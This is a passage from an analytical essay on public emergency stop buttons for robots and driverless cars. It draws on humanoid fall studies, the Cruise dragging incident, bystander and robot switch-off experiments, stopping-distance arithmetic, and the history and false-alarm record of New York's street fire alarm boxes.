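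They also trained the software to detect when an upright stop is no longer possible and switch the joints to damping, which resists movement without holding the robot up. In a simulated test of 16,161 stops, always trying to stay upright produced 797 falls. The software detected all but 31 of these, but it also damped 1,491 robots that would have stayed standing, so 2,288 robots would end up on the floor instead of 797. This is worthwhile only if a damped fall is much gentler on bystanders than a failed attempt to stay upright, which the study did not measure.

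The team then ran five movements on a real G1, 30 times each. The three easiest movements led to three, one and one failures, and the hardest led to 28. For the remaining movement, the paper gives both one failure in 30 and a rate of 50 percent. The researchers had not recorded the robot's pose, so they inferred the falls from the output of the same software they were testing. The hardware trials are therefore weak evidence that the software is accurate.

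A robot can also stay on its feet and still hurt someone while stopping. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, had a G1 stop by standing still and moving its arms to a set position. They sampled moments evenly from 54 simulated runs of a task beside a conveyor. Stopping at 28.7 percent of those moments led to a collision or a fall, typically because the upper body hit something while the legs stood still. The stopping program did not account for the surroundings, so the robot could hit a bystander beside it as easily as the conveyor. In a separate test, extra floor friction raised the share of unsafe moments from 30.5 to 36.8 percent, because the feet gripped and the robot tipped over them.

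The researchers trained a monitor to recognise these moments. On the real robot it identified 94.1 percent of the unsafe ones but only 70 percent of the safe ones. In simulation, a stricter setting caught over 99 percent of the unsafe moments. They argue that this satisfies safety integrity level 2, which seems too generous because accuracy on test cases doesn't measure how often the computer or its sensors fail. Three of the researchers also worked on the Siemens study, which more cautiously states that such a monitor offers no certifiable guarantee.

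### Robots that kneel, fold or lock

Several makers say their machines stop more stably. Agility Robotics fits its humanoid, Digit, with a category 1 stop, according to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* and Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations*. For that to work, Digit must end the stop in a position it can hold with its motors off.

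Sitting or kneeling is an obvious candidate for the resting position. Agility says its newest model, Digit 5, watches for people and responds by avoiding them, stopping or sitting down. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a promotional video in which the robot drops to its knees as someone comes round a corner. This is a protective stop, but a button could trigger the same movement.

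Neura Robotics makes a two-legged robot that weighs 176 pounds (80 kilograms). Its founder told Mint that if a joint fails and the robot can't regain its balance, it will collapse onto itself like an imploding building. This should protect people standing a metre away, but not a toddler at its feet. Satyress, a Californian company, says ThreeHalves, its four-legged rescue machine, has fail-safe brakes and pin locks, though the machine is not autonomous. Locked legs could hold it up without power. However, ChinaTechNews' *Terrifying Rescue Robot Comes With Instructions To ‘Kill It’* (2026) notes that some people online suspect the whole thing is an art project.

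ISO is working on a standard, ISO 25785-1, for robots that fall when they lose power. ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* reports that more than 120 experts from 17 countries are taking part and that publication is due around May 2028. The standard covers industrial mobile robots, so it may well not cover a humanoid that dances in a restaurant.

### The Cruise car that stopped and then moved

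A moving car keeps rolling when its motor loses power, so a driverless car has to brake first and then set its parking brake. Even then, it may be stopped in a traffic lane, where other drivers can hit it and it may block an ambulance. Engineers therefore often prefer to have a car in difficulty pull over.

On 2 October 2023, a car in San Francisco struck a woman and threw her in front of a driverless Cruise taxi, which ran over her. Fortune (2024) reports that the taxi detected her and stopped, but wrongly classified the crash as a side impact. It then pulled over, dragging the trapped woman 20 feet (6 metres). She survived with severe injuries. According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, the engineering consultancy Exponent found that the taxi decided to pull over because its software had misjudged where the woman was, which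 part of the taxi had hit her and where the taxi itself was.

The second movement was meant to make things safer. Philip Koopman explains in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) that the taxi was trying to reach a minimal risk condition, the industry's term for the state an automated car should seek when it can't safely continue. In *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), he argues that Cruise could have avoided the dragging by making the car wait for remote confirmation before it moved again. That might well have worked, since the remote assistance staff seem to have known about the dragging almost at once.

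Koopman relied on a law firm's investigation that Cruise had commissioned. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith points out that the firm's clients included both Cruise and its owner, General Motors (Smith, 2024). This is a reason for caution about the investigation's findings on what executives knew, but less so about its account of the second movement, because that account reflects badly on Cruise.

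A car that has hit someone should stay where it is until a person who can see around and underneath it allows it to move. The same should apply after a bystander presses the emergency stop, because the bystander may have seen something the sensors missed. Waiting will sometimes be the wrong choice, most obviously on a level crossing with a train coming. A remote operator would have only seconds to spot the danger, so a driverless car shouldn't enter a crossing unless it has room to clear it.

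### A rule, and the person it might trap

The two accidents suggest that a safe state should require neither power nor further movement. The train stayed put only while an engine was running, and the taxi was at rest until its own software moved it.

A wheeled robot can safely come to rest on spring-applied brakes. Balanced standing is unsuitable as a final state because a software fault, a hard shove or an empty battery can still bring the robot down, but it is a good first stage if the robot then lowers itself slowly into a position it can hold with its motors off. The stop isn't complete until the robot has finished lowering itself, and a short pause before it starts to do so would give people time to step back.

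Suppose a robot arm has pinned someone's hand against a table. Locking the brakes stops the arm from pressing harder, but much of the pressure remains and the person can't push the arm away. Releasing every brake could be worse, since an arm above someone's chest would drop. The motors could lift the arm, but that takes power and some knowledge of how the person is trapped.

NimbRo's designers gave their robot two emergency stops. The first is wireless and cuts power to the wheels while making the arms hold their position. The support crew can then press buttons on the arms to guide them by hand. The second is a switch on the robot that disconnects the battery. Everything shuts down, including the computer, and mechanical brakes lock the arms.

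The wireless stop is gentler on a trapped person, as long as somebody present knows about the buttons on the arms. But it depends on a radio link, working software and the battery. A bystander's button should cut the power instead, because that still works when the software has failed. For public use, the designers would need to add wheel brakes, and they should cut power only to the motors so that the computer can still call for help.

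They would also have to change what happens after a collision. When an arm hits something hard enough to trip its built-in protection, Lenz and colleagues' robot restarts the arm automatically, unless someone has pressed the manual stop. The arm then moves gradually to wherever the operator's arm now is. This made sense in a competition where the crew could not step in without ending the run. In a shop, an automatic restart would repeat Cruise's mistake, because the arm could start moving while someone's hand was still under it.

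To allow for a trapped hand, the rule should forbid the machine only from moving of its own accord, so that people can still move it. A mechanical lever that releases one brake only while held down would let a bystander swing the machine's arm aside with the power off. Anyone could safely use these levers for wheels on level ground and for joints that swing sideways. A joint that holds up the arm's weight needs a counterbalance first, because releasing its brake could otherwise drop the arm on the trapped hand.

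## Experiments on whether and how fast people press

Even a machine with a well-chosen safe state keeps going until someone presses its stop button. Psychologists have staged emergencies since the 1960s to see who acts and how soon. These experiments show how people notice a danger and decide whether to act, though most did not involve machines.

### Alone, in a group and in a crowd

In *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Latané and Darley (1968) asked male students to fill in a questionnaire in a small waiting room. Smoke then began to enter through a wall vent, and the researchers watched for up to six minutes to see whether anyone would report it.

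Of the 24 students who sat alone, 18 (75 percent) reported the smoke. Ten others each sat with two confederates, people secretly working for the researchers, who glanced at the smoke, shrugged and went on writing. Only one of the ten reported it, while the rest coughed, waved the smoke away and kept working. The researchers also tested eight groups of three students with no confederates. Someone reported the smoke in only three of these groups, even after it had filled the room, according to a psychology textbook from CNM, a community college in New Mexico.

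If each student in a group of three had been as likely to act as a student alone, and had decided independently, the chance of at least one report would have been

$$1 - (1 - 0.75)^3 \approx 0.98$$

The actual figure was 38 percent, so a group of three was less likely to report the smoke than one person alone. Students in groups also took longer to notice it. The typical student alone saw the smoke within about five seconds, while those in groups took about 20, perhaps because it is rude to stare around a room full of strangers. Students who didn't report the smoke looked calm to one another, and they said they had taken it for something harmless, such as steam.

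In a companion experiment, reported in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (Darley and Latané, 1968), the same researchers had students talk over an intercom from separate rooms, so they couldn't see one another. The students then heard a recording of what seemed to be another participant having an epileptic seizure. Among those who believed nobody else could hear it, 85 percent went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 62 percent of those who thought one other person was listening and 31 percent of those who thought four others were.

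Those percentages are for individuals, but the person having the seizure needs only one listener to act. If real listeners had behaved like the participants and decided independently, which is plausible when nobody can see what the others are doing, the chances of at least one acting would have been as follows.

| People listening | Chance that a given person acts | Chance that at least one acts |
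|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 85% |
| 2 | 62% | 86% |
| 5 | 31% | 84% |

As the group grew, each person became far less likely to help, but the victim's chances of getting help barely changed. The chances were this similar partly by luck, because the conditions with the smallest and largest groups had only 13 students each. Still, the result shows how a victim can be reasonably likely to get help in a crowd where many people do nothing.

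Bystanders in real crowds seem even more likely to help. *Would I be Helped?*, by Philpot, Liebst and colleagues, examined security camera footage of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Lancaster and Cape Town, ranging from heated arguments to serious violence. At least one bystander intervened in 90.9 percent of them. On average, just under four of about 16 bystanders intervened. Each additional bystander raised the odds that someone would help by about 10 percent, so ten more people multiplied the odds by about 2.6.

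The 90.9 percent figure depends partly on what counts as help. Philpot and colleagues counted calming gestures and consoling the victim, as well as pulling the fighters apart. But the footage had no sound, so they missed anyone who intervened only by shouting. They cite earlier studies with much lower figures, including one based on official case files in which bystanders tried to mediate in only 10.8 percent of incidents. Video is better evidence than a case file, because police have little reason to record every stranger who held someone back.

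The smoke experiment and the camera study are therefore compatible. The smoke experiment mostly shows how the presence of others affects an individual's response, while the camera study shows how the number of bystanders affects whether a victim gets help. The situations also differed in how clear the danger was, since smoke from a vent could be steam but a fight is easy to recognize. The conflicts lasted more than three minutes on average, which gave hesitant bystanders time to reconsider, and the researchers recorded whether help came, not how quickly.

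An emergency involving a machine could be clear or ambiguous. Someone screaming under a delivery robot is as clear as a street fight, and a bystander will probably do something. A robot flailing to music, as at Haidilao, is more like the smoke. Even in the clear case, 90 percent is too high an estimate of the chance that someone presses the button. People can break up a fight with their hands and voices, but they can use a stop button only if they have noticed it. They may well start by pulling at the robot, as the restaurant's staff did.

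Bystanders may have paid the machine little attention before an emergency. In *Peek into the 'White-Box'*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a white robot the size of a sidewalk delivery robot get stuck in front of obstacles at three public locations over nine days. The robot had eyepieces that opened to show passers-by why it was stuck. In the first days, most people walked past with hardly a glance. The team added a flagpole that waved and pointed, which made no significant difference, and then a two-note beep. The robot threatened nobody, so people had no urgent reason to stop. Still, the study suggests that designers cannot rely on a robot's appearance alone to attract bystanders when it has quietly pinned someone's coat.

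### Switching off a robot that objects

Some experiments have asked people to switch off a robot. In *Daisy, Daisy, Give me your answer do!*, Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues (2007) had people play a puzzle game for eight minutes with iCat, a 38-centimetre robot with a movable face. The robot gave either clever or poor advice, and was either polite or pushy. Participants knew that they would have to switch it off afterwards, which would erase its memory and personality forever. When the experimenter gave the instruction to do so over a walkie-talkie, the robot began to beg. Its speech slowed as the participant turned the dial towards "off".

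All 38 people whose results Bartneck and colleagues analysed switched the robot off. Those with the clever, polite robot took 34.5 seconds on average from the instruction to the end of the dial's turn, compared with 11.8 seconds for those with the pushy robot that gave poor advice. Turning the dial accounted for only a second or two of this. The groups had between 8 and 11 people each, and the researchers urge great care with the results.

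In *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching the robot off?* (Horstmann, Bock and colleagues, 2018), 85 participants each spent about ten minutes planning a week and answering questions with Nao, a small humanoid robot. The experimenter then said over a loudspeaker, "If you would like to, you can switch off the robot." For about half of the participants, the robot pleaded to stay on and said it was scared.

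Thirteen of the 43 people who heard the plea left the robot on, compared with one of the 42 who didn't hear it. Some of those who left it on said they felt sorry for the robot or didn't want to act against its will, while others were curious about what it would do next or afraid of doing something wrong. People who tried to switch it off took an average of 10 seconds to start if it had pleaded and 4.7 seconds if it hadn't. The average delay was longest, at 14.4 seconds, when the robot had been businesslike until it pleaded. Horstmann and colleagues had expected a chatty, personal robot to cause the most hesitation, and they suggest that the businesslike robot's plea clashed with the impression people had formed of it.

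Everyone in the earlier experiment switched the robot off, while 13 people in the later one did not, perhaps because the first group was instructed to and the second was given a choice. People tend to do as experimenters tell them. Horstmann and colleagues describe another study in which every participant obeyed an instruction to smash a small robot with a hammer. A bystander in a shopping centre has to decide alone, as Nao's users did. But those users had no reason to switch the robot off, since it was harmless and the session was over. We can therefore infer very little from the 30 percent who left it on about what people would do if it were standing on a child's hand. A modest practical lesson is that a machine for public use shouldn't talk to people in a way that makes them reluctant to stop it.

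In the same experiment, 35 of the 71 people who tried to switch Nao off needed more than one attempt, and eight of those needed between four and seven. Eleven participants needed help from the experimenter. The experimenter had pointed out the button and explained how it worked less than half an hour or so earlier. People probably had trouble because a short press made the robot give a status report, and only holding the button down switched it off. Some people seem to have pressed the robot's hand or head instead of the button.

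A single-action emergency stop should be much easier to use. But many robots also have an ordinary power button, and a frightened person may press that instead. If half of a group of university students couldn't work such a button on the first try in a quiet room, a manufacturer shouldn't expect a stranger to manage it in an emergency. A brief press of the power button should therefore also stop a moving robot.

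Nearly all of Horstmann and colleagues' participants were students, with an average age of 23, and most of Bartneck and colleagues' had ties to a technical university. Both groups had volunteered, knew they were in an experiment and had spent several minutes with the robot. An older shopper encountering a robot for the first time might take longer to work out its controls, but someone who has never talked to it may also feel less sorry for it. Researchers can test this ethically by staging a convincing malfunction near an actor and timing how long strangers take to find the button.

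### The ready hand and the surprised shopper

The hesitation times above are poor estimates of reaction time, because nobody was in danger or had any other reason to hurry. Driving is a better guide to how quickly people respond to a sudden hazard. American road designers allow 2.5 seconds for a driver to notice something in the road and start braking, even though the driver is already looking ahead with a foot near the pedal.

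Factory workers also take time to react when a robot arm moves unexpectedly. In the 1980s, Helander, Karwan and Etherton studied how quickly people react to dangerous arm movements. Machine builders deal with the delay largely by slowing the arm. ISO 10218-1, the standard for industrial robots, limits an arm to 250 millimetres per second while someone nearby guides it with hand controls. If that person takes a second to react, the arm can move 25 centimetres.

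*Somatic Safety* (Benford, Caleb-Solly and colleagues, 2025) offers a rare close look at people whose only job was to press an emergency stop. It describes a series of dance workshops in which professional dancers, some with disabilities, could touch, hold and move robot arms. One team member stood by with an emergency stop for each arm. The researchers filmed the sessions and later transcribed three episodes second by second, two of which tested the judgement of the person at the button.

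During a workshop on 6 February 2024, someone mistakenly replayed a movement on the wrong robot arm while a dancer was leaning back on cushions beside it with her prostheses off. The operator of the stop button already had her hand over it. Twelve seconds into a video clip of the incident, she shifted her gaze to follow the end of the robot arm as it sank. By 20 seconds, the dancer had drawn in her arms and the person at the computer had stood up with a worried noise. At 27 seconds, the robot arm changed direction and moved quickly towards the dancer's legs. The operator pressed the button at 29 seconds, when the robot arm was close to the dancer's thigh. It stopped with a loud clunk and does not seem to have hit the dancer.

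This operator was close to the best case. She knew the robot, was watching it, had her hand in position and had been growing uneasy for more than ten seconds. She still took about two seconds to press the button after the arm turned. The transcript gives times only to the nearest second, so the delay could have been somewhat shorter or longer. Afterwards she said she had worried that she hadn't pressed the button properly, and the team suggested practising beforehand to learn how it feels. The cushions, meant to make the dancers safer, may have made it harder for the dancer to get away.

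In another improvisation that day, a robot arm swung down and lightly struck a dancer's back. A button-holder watched with a pained expression and a hand over the button but did not press it. The dancer had been taking risks deliberately, and the button-holder decided to trust the dancer's skill, while wondering, "should I make the decision to shut it down?" The dancer later called the improvisation one of the nicest moments with the robot, so not pressing may have been the right choice.

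These two moments in an art project show that a person can see a machine hit someone, have a finger over the button, and still hold back for a sensible reason, but they can't show how often people hesitate. The ISO 13850 rule that nobody should have to weigh the consequences of pressing covers hazards such as a falling load, but the people holding the button were worried about spoiling a performance. A shopper might worry about looking foolish or having to pay for the delivery. Better brakes won't ease those worries, but it might help to post a sign saying that anyone may press the button and nobody will have to pay.

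### From seconds to metres

Let $v$ be the machine's speed, $t$ the total delay before its brakes act and $a$ the rate at which it then slows down. If the braking is steady, the machine travels

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

A machine's stopping distance is the distance it covers while people and electronics respond, plus its braking distance. If the response takes 3 seconds, a delivery robot moving at 1.67 metres per second (6 kilometres per hour) and braking at 1 metre per second squared covers 5.0 metres before the brakes act and 1.4 metres while braking, or 6.4 metres in all. With the same delay, a driverless car moving at 11.1 metres per second (40 kilometres per hour) and braking at 5 metres per second squared covers 33.3 metres and then another 12.3, or 45.6 metres in all.

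These speeds and braking rates are assumptions, and 3 seconds is a demanding target. A stranger would have only a second more than the operator with her hand over the button, and a shopper five metres from a wall button would need about three and a half seconds just to walk there. The table therefore also includes a 10-second delay and a slower robot that brakes at the same rate as the delivery robot.

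| | 1 second's delay | 3 seconds' delay | 10 seconds' delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow robot, 0.5 m/s | 0.6 m | 1.6 m | 5.1 m |
| Delivery robot, 1.67 m/s | 3.1 m | 6.4 m | 18 m |
| Driverless car, 11.1 m/s | 23 m | 46 m | 123 m |

Most of the delivery robot's stopping distance comes from the delay. Doubling the strength of its brakes would shorten the distance by 0.7 metres, whereas cutting the delay from 3 seconds to 1.5 would shorten it by 2.5 metres. Moving the button to where people can reach it without taking a step is therefore likely to help more than improving the brakes.

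The formula can also be turned round to give the time available. If a person is standing at distance $D$ in the machine's path, someone has to get the brakes on within

$$t = \frac{D}{v} - \frac{v}{2a}$$

For the delivery robot and a person two metres away, this is 0.36 seconds, too short even for someone with a finger on the button. At five metres it is 2.2 seconds, about as long as the workshop operator took. For the slow robot at two metres it is 3.75 seconds, which gives an attentive bystander some chance. A public button can therefore prevent a collision if the robot is slow enough, but at higher speeds it mainly limits what happens afterwards.

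### Harms that outlast the delay

A single blow is over in a fraction of a second. A humanoid that has clearly lost its balance hits the ground roughly a second later. A car that travels 33 metres before its brakes act will hit a person 30 metres ahead at full speed. A bystander can't press a button in time to prevent these harms unless somebody sees the trouble coming. Otherwise, preventing them requires the machine's own sensors, a lower speed or more distance from people.

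Other harms continue for as long as the machine runs. If a robot strikes once a second and would have gone on for a minute, a stop that takes effect after 3 seconds prevents all but about three of the blows. A wheel that has caught a scarf, or a gripper that is still closing on a hand, keeps doing damage until the motor stops. Even a stop that takes 10 seconds may be well worth having in these cases, although it doesn't by itself free the person. The person caught may also be the one closest to a button on the machine, which is a good reason to put one there as well as on the wall.

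Bystanders may not act even when they have time. A man caught in an escalator at Davis station in Massachusetts died although other passengers were nearby.

A late press can reduce the harm from dragging more than the harm from a blow, but less than the harm from a trapped hand. Even at walking pace, the Cruise taxi would have dragged the woman six metres in little more than four seconds, so a bystander who took 3 seconds to stop it would have spared her less than a third of the distance. But a press during the taxi's first halt could have prevented all of the dragging, provided the stop blocked any further movement. A bystander who is too late to prevent a collision should therefore still press the button, even if the machine is standing still.

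## The record of public fire alarms

Street fire alarm boxes have been open to public use for about 150 years, so they offer a much longer record than experiments on bystanders, which last minutes. A street box is a metal case on a post or wall that sends its location to the fire department when someone pulls a lever or presses a button. New York's boxes are especially well documented, partly because the city went to court to get rid of them.

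### From trusted keyholders to any passer-by

Boston switched on the first municipal fire alarm system in April 1852, with 45 boxes, 40 miles of wire and 16 alarm bells, according to When and Where in Boston's *Boston Fire Department Alarm System begins operation*. Its inventors, William Channing and Moses Farmer, based it on the telegraph. The user turned a crank to move a notched wheel, whose notches sent the box's number down the wire as a series of pulses. Ingenium's museum record *Box, alarm* describes how clockwork later drove the wheel, so the user only had to pull a lever.

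Early alarm boxes needed a key, so most passers-by could not use them. Police officers and night watchmen held keys, and the Boston Fire Historical Society's *Fire Alarm Hardware* explains that into the 1870s the only residents with keys were trusted citizens living nearby. Anyone else who saw a fire had to find a keyholder first. A model that needed no key appeared in 1875.

False alarms became a problem almost as soon as the boxes spread, because some people enjoyed watching fire engines race to nonexistent fires. Invention & Technology's *False Alarms* adds that Channing had foreseen this in 1852. Without counts from before and after the change to keyless boxes, we cannot tell how many false alarms the locks prevented or how many fires grew while someone looked for a key.

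### Voice boxes and silent calls in New York

New York recorded 262,998 false alarms in 1977, according to a New York Times figure cited in Metro US's *Emergency Call Buttons*. The older boxes had only a lever, so dispatchers knew where someone had pulled it but not why, and they sent fire engines every time. In 1973 the city had begun installing voice boxes, which have separate buttons for fire and police and let the caller talk to a dispatcher.

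Later in the 1970s, the fire department stopped sending engines to voice boxes between 11 a.m. and 11 p.m. unless the dispatcher heard someone asking for help. Fire Engineering's *False Alarm Rate Decreases In New York City* reports that false alarms fell by nearly 40 percent in the first half of the following year, compared with the same period a year earlier. Mayor Ed Koch said the rule had saved at least 60,000 trips, and that the city knew of only four real fires in which someone had pressed the button without speaking.

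The rule probably explains only part of the drop. The fire commissioner also cited smoke detectors, changes to welfare and insurance rules, and greater public awareness of fire. The count may also have fallen partly because nobody went to check the silent calls.

The federal judge Sweet (1996) found in *Civic Ass'n of Deaf of NYC v. Giuliani* that 93 percent of calls from New York's alarm boxes in 1993 were false alarms, repeats of alarms from other sources, or silent daytime calls. But the system still mattered, because 15,380 calls that year gave the only warning of a fire or other emergency. If these were the remaining 7 percent, people used the city's 16,300 boxes about 220,000 times that year, or roughly 13 times per box.

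People then came to make most genuine reports by mobile phone. A later ruling in *Civic Association of the Deaf v. City of New York* (Sweet, 2011) gives the figures.

| | 1997 | 2003 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine fire and medical emergencies | 388,947 | 403,194 | 481,294 |
| Reported from a street box | 8,996 | 3,918 | 1,770 |
| Share reported from a box | 2.3% | 1.0% | 0.4% |

In 2009, 85 percent of the 12,931 incidents reported to the fire department from street boxes were malicious false alarms, compared with 3.1 percent of those from all other sources. The boxes supplied 2.7 percent of the department's calls and 43.3 percent of its malicious ones. That was about 11,000 malicious alarms from 15,000 boxes, or less than one per box that year. The share was so high largely because people with real emergencies had stopped using the boxes. The number of false alarms per year is therefore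 a more useful measure of how much trouble a control causes than the percentage of alarms that are false.

The boxes also fell into disrepair. The fire department tested the voice boxes every day, yet the share of all boxes out of service rose from 1.9 percent in 2003 to 9.4 percent in 2010. Daily testing is not enough unless someone repairs the broken buttons. When the department had no replacement for a faulty voice box, it covered the box with an out-of-service sign, which saved people from wasting time on it. Sweet notes a growing public belief that the boxes did not work.

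### Callers who cannot speak

The newer voice boxes were harder to use for people who couldn't speak or hear the dispatcher. Deaf people could use the lever boxes like anyone else, because every pull brought an engine. For the voice boxes, the department devised a code in which a deaf caller tapped a set pattern on the box and dispatchers treated the call as a request for help.

In 1995 New York City shut down some 4,000 fire alarm boxes as the first phase of a plan to remove them all. The Civic Association of the Deaf sued, and Judge Robert Sweet blocked the plan the next year under federal disability law, because the city's public telephones gave deaf people no adequate way to report a fire from the street. In 1997 he also ruled against new single-button boxes, because deaf callers could not use them to indicate whether they needed fire or police.

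The city tried again in 2010, proposing that deaf people tap the code into payphones. Sweet refused in 2011. Nobody seemed to have tested the code on payphones, and it had largely failed in tests on the voice boxes. A deaf person could not hear whether a payphone had a dial tone, and the city's inspections found 17 to 25 percent of payphones out of order. The voice boxes were not much better at confirming that a call had gone through. They were originally designed to vibrate when a dispatcher answered, but the vibration didn't work.

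Dispatchers recorded only 43 tapping calls from 2007 to 2009. Thirty-seven were malicious, and only one was about a real fire, which had already prompted 16 other calls. The court found little evidence that the city had effectively taught deaf residents the tapping code, so the low number of calls may not mean that they didn't need it.

A public stop has an advantage here because the person pressing it can usually see whether the machine has halted. That advantage disappears if the machine waits for the person to speak before it stops. Pressing the button alone has to stop the machine, and any questions can come afterward over a speaker and a screen.

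### Malicious, well-meant and equipment-caused alarms

The government publishes counts of false alarms in England by cause. The figures below are for the year ending June 2026 and come from *Fire statistics* by Fire Risk Assessment Network, a commercial site that restates the government's data.

| Cause of the false alarm | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | 178,003 | 68% |
| Good intent | 77,028 | 30% |
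| Malice | 5,546 | 2% |

The "good intent" category covers calls from people who believed there was a fire. Accidental presses do not have their own category. The official definition of equipment-caused alarms includes those that people set off by accident, so alarms caused by someone leaning on a call point are counted with those from faulty detectors.

Malicious alarms have been falling for years. International Fire and Safety Journal's *Fire and rescue services in England attend 600,000 incidents* reports that they fell 10 percent in England in 2024, to 5,885. Alarms caused by equipment have risen, and were more than 20 percent higher in the year ending September 2025 than a decade earlier, according to PSI Magazine's *Unwanted fire alarm concerns highlighted*. The City of New York reports that its malicious alarms, from all sources, fell by about 16 percent in the first four months of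 its 2026 financial year.

England's 2 percent and New York's 85 percent measure different things. The English figure includes hoax phone calls, and its total includes a huge number of alarms from automatic detectors. The New York figure covers only controls that strangers can reach on the street. Neither directly estimates how often people would misuse a button on a robot. The English figures suggest that a robot's owner should log faults and presses separately, because supervising teenagers better can reduce misuse but not wiring faults.

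### Attempts to deter pranksters

Most of the measured results come from cities that made callers speak or removed their alarm boxes. *Public Speakers* (1977), a short article in a police communications journal, reports that Saginaw, Michigan, halved its false alarms with 200 voice boxes. In New York, false alarms from street boxes fell by about 14 percent from 1993 to 1994 after the fire department hired a part-time dispatcher to help screen voice calls at the busiest times.

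San Jose, California, removed all 414 of its fire alarm boxes in mid-1976, and its false alarm rate halved within a year, according to Fire Engineering's *False Alarm Rate Cut By Removing Alarm Boxes*. In an earlier survey, only 25 of 1,537 box alarms were for real fires, and the fire chief said someone had almost always phoned in the same fire just before or after. By the 1980s, 20 of 43 large American cities in a survey cited by Fire Engineering's *Street fire alarm boxes leaving the Boston area* had removed all their boxes.

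These are simple before-and-after comparisons, and New York's commissioner had already named several other possible causes of a fall. Still, reductions of around half in several cities are too large to dismiss, and having to speak to a dispatcher would plausibly deter pranksters.

Some designers tried to make pulling the lever unpleasant. doc.surf's *Fire alarm call box*, a copy of a Wikipedia article, describes boxes with an "ear-shattering" wail and others that handcuffed the user to a detachable part of the box until police or firefighters arrived with a key. The handcuff would also have held anyone reporting a real fire. The article gives no figures for the effect of either design.

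New York fitted a metal flap over the buttons of its voice boxes. Metro US says the flap failed to discourage pranks and accidental calls, but again gives no figures. Indoors, some building owners fit covers that sound a small local siren when lifted, so that people nearby look round before the main alarm goes off. The idea is sensible, but there seem to be no independent measurements of its effect, or of the effects of double-action handles, dyes that stain the user's hands, or cameras aimed at call points.

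The evidence for fines is weak, and a worse problem is that they can discourage people from calling for help. Boardman, a township in Ohio, began charging $25 for each false police alarm after the third in a year. The Vindicator's *Fines fail to reduce false alarms* reports that police there still answered nearly 2,500 false alarms in just over seven months of 2001. One local official said the fine was too small to matter, but he did not want a much tougher law because elsewhere owners had told their security firms not to call the police. These fines applied to owners of automatic alarms rather than pranksters, but a bystander who fears a fine has a similar reason not to press an emergency stop. A sign threatening a fine would undermine the promise, suggested earlier for public stops, that nobody will have to pay.

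### When people stop believing an alarm

Repeated false alarms also affect the people expected to respond. In a 1995 experiment by James Bliss, Richard Gilson and John Deaton, students working on another task heard alarms that were true 25, 50 or 75 percent of the time. Most answered the alarms about as often as the alarms were true. This is a reasonable way to divide attention in a laboratory, but responding to fire alarms this way would mean ignoring many real fires.

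Car alarms are an extreme case outside the laboratory. Transportation Alternatives (2003), a New York campaign group, reported that 95 to 99 percent of car alarms were false and that under 1 percent of people said they would call the police on hearing one. The group wanted fewer car alarms, so it had an interest in making them look useless, and people may not do what they say in a survey. Even so, most people who have lived on a city street will find the figure believable.

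This evidence concerns whether people respond, not how much longer they take, and none of it involves a building's fire alarm. New York's rule on silent calls is more relevant. After years of false alarms, the fire department decided in advance to ignore silent calls for half the day. The results were fairly good, but a silent caller with a real fire during those hours was ignored, just as if the dispatcher had stopped believing the alarm.

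### One press in four hundred

Suppose that a robot meets one real emergency in ten years, that bystanders press the button in 30 percent of emergencies, and that pranksters press it once a month. All three numbers are assumptions. The robot then gets 0.03 needed presses and 12 prank presses a year, so the chance that a given press is real is

$$P(\text{real} \mid \text{press}) = \frac{0.1 \times 0.3}{0.1 \times 0.3 + 12} \approx 0.0025$$

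About one press in 400 would be real. Even if bystanders pressed in every emergency, only one press in 121 would be real, because emergencies are so rare. One prank a month is close to the 13 calls per box that New York seems to have had in 1993, most of them useless. At the 2009 rate of about 0.7 malicious alarms per box, one press in 25 would be real.

The owner can either screen out pranks or shorten the interruption each one causes. Suppose a false stop keeps the robot out of service for five minutes, and a screening system would reject 90 percent of pranks but also 10 percent of real presses. The owner could instead leave the button unchanged and have staff check and restart the robot within 30 seconds.

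| | False stops a year | Minutes lost a year | Emergencies in which someone stops the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 12 | 60 | 30% |
| Screening | 1.2 | 6 | 27% |
| Fast restart | 12 | 6 | 30% |
| Fast restart and an easier button | 24 | 12 | 60% |

Screening and the fast restart save the same amount of time, but screening also blocks some real presses. Even though it rejects nine pranks in ten, only about one in 45 of the presses it accepts is real. The fast restart also makes a bigger button with no lid practical, because each false stop wastes so little time. If that button doubles both the pranks and the real presses, as in the last row, the robot loses only 12 minutes a year, a fifth of the original figure, and bystanders stop it in twice as many emergencies.

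The table also makes screening look better than it is, because it assumes that screening takes no time. New York's fire department required its dispatchers to answer a voice box within ten seconds. That is quick for a fire, but the delivery robot in the earlier stopping-distance example would travel nearly 17 metres in that time. Any check on whether the press was justified should therefore come after the stop and before the restart.

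The weakness of the fast restart is that an employee may do it without checking the robot. An employee who looks after 20 such robots would clear 240 pranks a year and see a real press about once every 20 months. The employee would soon expect a prank and could easily restart a robot that has someone's coat in its wheel. The procedure must therefore make the employee look at the robot first, in person or through a camera that shows the floor around it. If this raises the restart time from 30 seconds to a minute, each robot loses only another six minutes a year in the case shown in the third row of the table.

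### Fire engines and stationary robots

A false fire alarm can empty a building or send a crew through traffic to the wrong place while a real fire burns elsewhere, so cities had good reason to screen calls or remove their alarm boxes. A false robot stop usually just delays a task, such as a lunch delivery, so most robot owners have much less reason to restrict or remove public stop buttons.

The difference is smaller for machines that are dangerous to stop, such as driverless cars and humanoids, and for a hospital robot carrying blood that a surgeon needs. Choosing between screening and open access is much harder if the designer can't make a false stop harmless.

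Telephones also displaced the boxes. A caller can give the fire department the same message as a street box, with more detail, so San Jose gave up little by removing its boxes. Telephones can't replace a robot's stop button in the same way, because calling the owner would take far longer than pressing the button, and the robot would keep moving in the meantime.

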